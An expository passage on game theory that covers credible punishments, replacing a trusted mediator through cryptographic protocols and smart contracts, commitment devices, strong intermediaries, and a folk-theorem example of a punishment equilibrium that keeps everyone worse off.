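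With an automatic device, such as a program, a contract or an agent with fixed instructions, the punishment happens whether or not the punisher still wants it at the time. The threat's credibility then depends on the other players knowing what the device will do and believing that its owner can't switch it off. An automatic punishment also falls on people who deviated by accident, whom a human punisher might have let off.

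### Replacing a trusted mediator

The credibility of punishments also determines whether players can do without a mediator. Hubáček and colleagues, whose work is discussed below, use a game in which each of two players can yield or go ahead:

| | Column yields | Column goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 15, 15 | 6, 21 |
| Row goes ahead | 21, 6 | 0, 0 |

If the players toss a public coin to decide who goes ahead, each averages 13.5. A mediator can do slightly better by choosing at random among the three cells other than 0, 0 and telling each player only what that player should do. A player who is told to go ahead knows that the other will yield, and gets 21. A player who is told to yield knows only that the other is equally likely to yield or to go ahead. Yielding and going ahead then both give 10.5 on average, so the player has no reason to disobey. Overall, each player averages 14.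 This is a correlated equilibrium, and it works only if the player who is told to yield doesn't learn what the other was told.

*Correlation Without Mediation* (Ben-Porath 1998) gives conditions under which two players can replace the mediator with a procedure before the game that does not directly affect their payoffs. Each player must have two different Nash equilibrium payoffs in the game. The probabilities in the mediator's lottery must be rational numbers, and each player's expected payoff from the lottery must be higher than in that player's worst Nash equilibrium. The players can then come as close as they like to the mediator's lottery without relying on threats they would not carry out. The game in the table meets these conditions, because each player gets 21 in one equilibrium and 6 in another, and expects 14 from the mediator's lottery.

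In 2000, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin proposed a cryptographic protocol in which the players carry out the mediator's random draw by exchanging encrypted messages. Each player can decode only his or her own recommendation. One player may learn a recommendation first and can break off the exchange if it is bad. The protocol deters this with a minimax punishment. In the game above, the punisher would go ahead, and the deviator's best response would be to yield and get 6. The punisher would get 21, and so would gladly carry out the threat. In many games, however, holding a player to the minimax payoff also hurts the punisher, so the threat is not credible.

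Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen (2013), in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, prove that no protocol of this kind can avoid the problem in every game. Players can replace the mediator without empty threats if and only if every possible recommendation gives its recipient an expected payoff at least as high as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. The game above meets this condition because the worst recommendation is worth 10.5 and the worst equilibrium 6. But Hubáček and colleagues construct games in which the mediator's lottery is better for both players than the only Nash equilibrium, while one recommendation leaves its recipient worse off than that equilibrium would.

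Suppose the lottery gives Ben 5 on average, the only Nash equilibrium gives him 4, and one of his recommendations is worth 3. If he receives that recommendation, he can send Anna his complete record of the protocol, which leaves him with no private information. The only stable way for them to continue is then to play the Nash equilibrium, so Ben gets 4 instead of 3. Anna could threaten to ignore the message or punish him for sending it, but she wouldn't want to do either once she had read it.

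Changing the order in which players learn their recommendations, or releasing both recommendations bit by bit, doesn't help, because Ben can still send his record after both players know what to do. The proof assumes that there is always time for one more message before the players act, so it doesn't cover the case where they must act the instant they receive their recommendations.

A protocol may also need stronger cryptography to achieve the mediator's result. One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, are enough for public lotteries between Nash equilibria, such as the coin toss worth 13.5. Hubáček and colleagues prove that a protocol that achieved 14 in the game above would also provide oblivious transfer, a more powerful tool that lets one person obtain a single item from another's list without revealing which item.

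*Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* uses oblivious transfer, but replaces the players' threats with deposits held by a program on a blockchain. The first player, Alice, obtains a secret random number that she can't tamper with and that determines her recommendation. She then prepares a shuffled list of possible recommendations for Bob, in the right proportions given her own, and Bob picks one by oblivious transfer. After both have acted, they reveal their secrets. If Bob can prove that Alice's list was wrong, he claims her deposit. The contract deters cheating only if the deposit is larger than anything Alice could gain by cheating.

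Alice might also fail to send the encrypted list, which is too long to publish cheaply. Bob can then ask the contract to make her publish it, and the two of them split the fee. If half the fee is too much for him, he can demand a single entry chosen at random. A rational Alice sends him the whole list privately to avoid the fees.

At the prices in the paper, an honest draw costs about $4.30, and a disputed draw costs about $14 in the version with short cryptographic proofs. In the game above, the mediator's lottery gives the two players only 1 more in total than a coin toss, so the scheme is worthwhile only if a unit of payoff is worth more than $4.30. The scheme works only for two players, and it can't prevent the deviation that Hubáček and colleagues describe, because the contract can't detect a private message in which Bob tells Alice what he was told to do.

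### Commitments that respond to other commitments

Mediators can't help in some games. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2007) give the example of two firms that can each enter a market or stay out. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two firms that both enter earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Entering is better whatever the other firm does, so a firm told by a mediator to stay out would ignore the advice. The only correlated equilibrium is for both to enter. Tennenholtz's programs, which randomise independently, can raise each firm's average earnings to at most 2.78.

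Kalai and colleagues prove that two players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each at least the minimax if they can hand the decision to devices that respond to each other. Each firm's device contains a lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices contain the same lottery, they add the two random numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result as the draw. For instance, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The firms might have agreed that the first firm enters alone if the result is below 0.5, in a lottery that gives each firm an average of 5. Neither firm can influence the odds, because adding a uniformly random number to any other number and dropping the whole part produces a uniformly random result.

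If the devices contain different lotteries, each carries out its fallback, the action that holds the other firm to its minimax payoff. A firm that asks for a better lottery therefore gets at most 1. The firm that loses the draw gets 0 and would rather enter and earn 1, so the agreement works only if that firm cannot reverse the decision.

These commitments are voluntary, because a firm can always play without a device. If it does, the other firm's device can respond to the absence of a commitment but not to the action the firm then takes. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a divorcing couple who can each hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma, neither spouse can do better than to hire a flexible lawyer, whatever the other does.

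The devices are as brittle as Tennenholtz's programs, because two players who write down slightly different lotteries end up punishing each other. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction requires substantial coordination to do better than minimax play.

### An intermediary who can turn everyone on a deviator

Players can also hand their decisions to a common intermediary, such as a platform or the organiser of a cartel. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, consider an intermediary who can make all the other players punish anyone who leaves, even if this hurts the punishers. Such an intermediary can sustain any joint lottery that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. A regulator mainly needs to know when only one outcome is possible, because the intermediary's power then makes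 no difference.

They prove that this happens exactly when some outcome has two properties. First, each player can guarantee at least her payoff from that outcome by doing her own part in it, whatever the others do. Second, every other combination of actions gives a lower total of the players' suitably rescaled payoffs. If an intermediary proposed anything else, at least one player would get less than she could guarantee by herself, so she would refuse to take part.

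Their example is a ring road with ten parking places, where two drivers park and parking costs 5. An inspector walks round the ring from a random starting point and can ticket only the first unpaid car, because the other driver sees this and leaves. If only one driver doesn't pay, she is sure to get a ticket. But if neither pays, one of them can reduce her risk to 1 in 10 by parking just beyond the other on the inspector's route. The ticket therefore has to cost more than 50 to make paying the best choice whatever the other driver does.

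A ticket of just over 10 is enough to leave only one possible outcome. If neither driver pays, their expected fines add up to one ticket, which is more than the 10 they would have paid in total for parking. At least one of them is worse off than if she had paid, so no intermediary can persuade both not to pay. Fining a single scapegoat is enough because the two drivers can't share the expected fine so that both benefit.

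The prisoner's dilemma fails the test, since mutual cooperation raises the total. A strong intermediary can therefore sustain cooperation, although defection is a dominant strategy. If the players are firms that cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay for it. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also study a weaker intermediary, who can't change what the others do when a player leaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, that intermediary can sustain only mutual defection.

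### A punishment that keeps everyone miserable

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the theory of AI, used the folk theorem to construct an outcome that is terrible for everybody. In every round, each of a hundred prisoners sets a dial from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the settings. All the prisoners want it as low as possible, and none of them can die or leave. In a single round, each prisoner's best choice is 30, whatever the others do.

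In Taylor's equilibrium, every prisoner sets her dial to 99. If anyone sets it lower than the rule prescribes, everybody must set theirs to 100 in the next round, and then they return to 99. A prisoner who turns her dial down to 30 lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees for one round, but raises it by 1 degree in the next. If she refuses to join the punishment, she lowers the temperature by at most 0.7 degrees and causes another round at 100. With a discount factor of at least 0.7, nobody gains by deviating alone, even during a punishment, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect.

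A small probability of punishment also works here. If δ is 0.999 and the punishment lasts 100 rounds, it has to follow only 0.73 per cent of the deviations from 99, provided that every deviation during the punishment restarts it.

Many readers objected that real people would never behave like this. The folk theorem doesn't predict that they would, since every temperature from 30 to 99.3 is possible in some equilibrium. Taylor's equilibrium also assumes that after somebody turns her dial down, the others still expect her to follow the rule in future. If they expected her to keep her dial at 30, some might join her.

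Only two prisoners would need to cooperate to escape. If both kept their dials at 30 for good, the temperature would never rise above 98.6, even if everyone else punished them in every round. Breaking a less extreme equilibrium takes more prisoners. If the rule prescribed 90, fourteen prisoners at 30 would still face 90.2 degrees under permanent punishment, so it would take fifteen to guarantee an improvement.

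The example shows that a deterrent can enforce a harmful rule as effectively as a useful one, even when everyone has the same interests and would prefer not to have the rule. It also gives a reason to limit how severe punishments can be. The prisoners need no punishment to keep the temperature at 30, since nobody gains by raising it. If the dials stopped at 40, any prisoner could keep the temperature at or below 39.9 by choosing 30, so no equilibrium could have an average temperature above 39.9.
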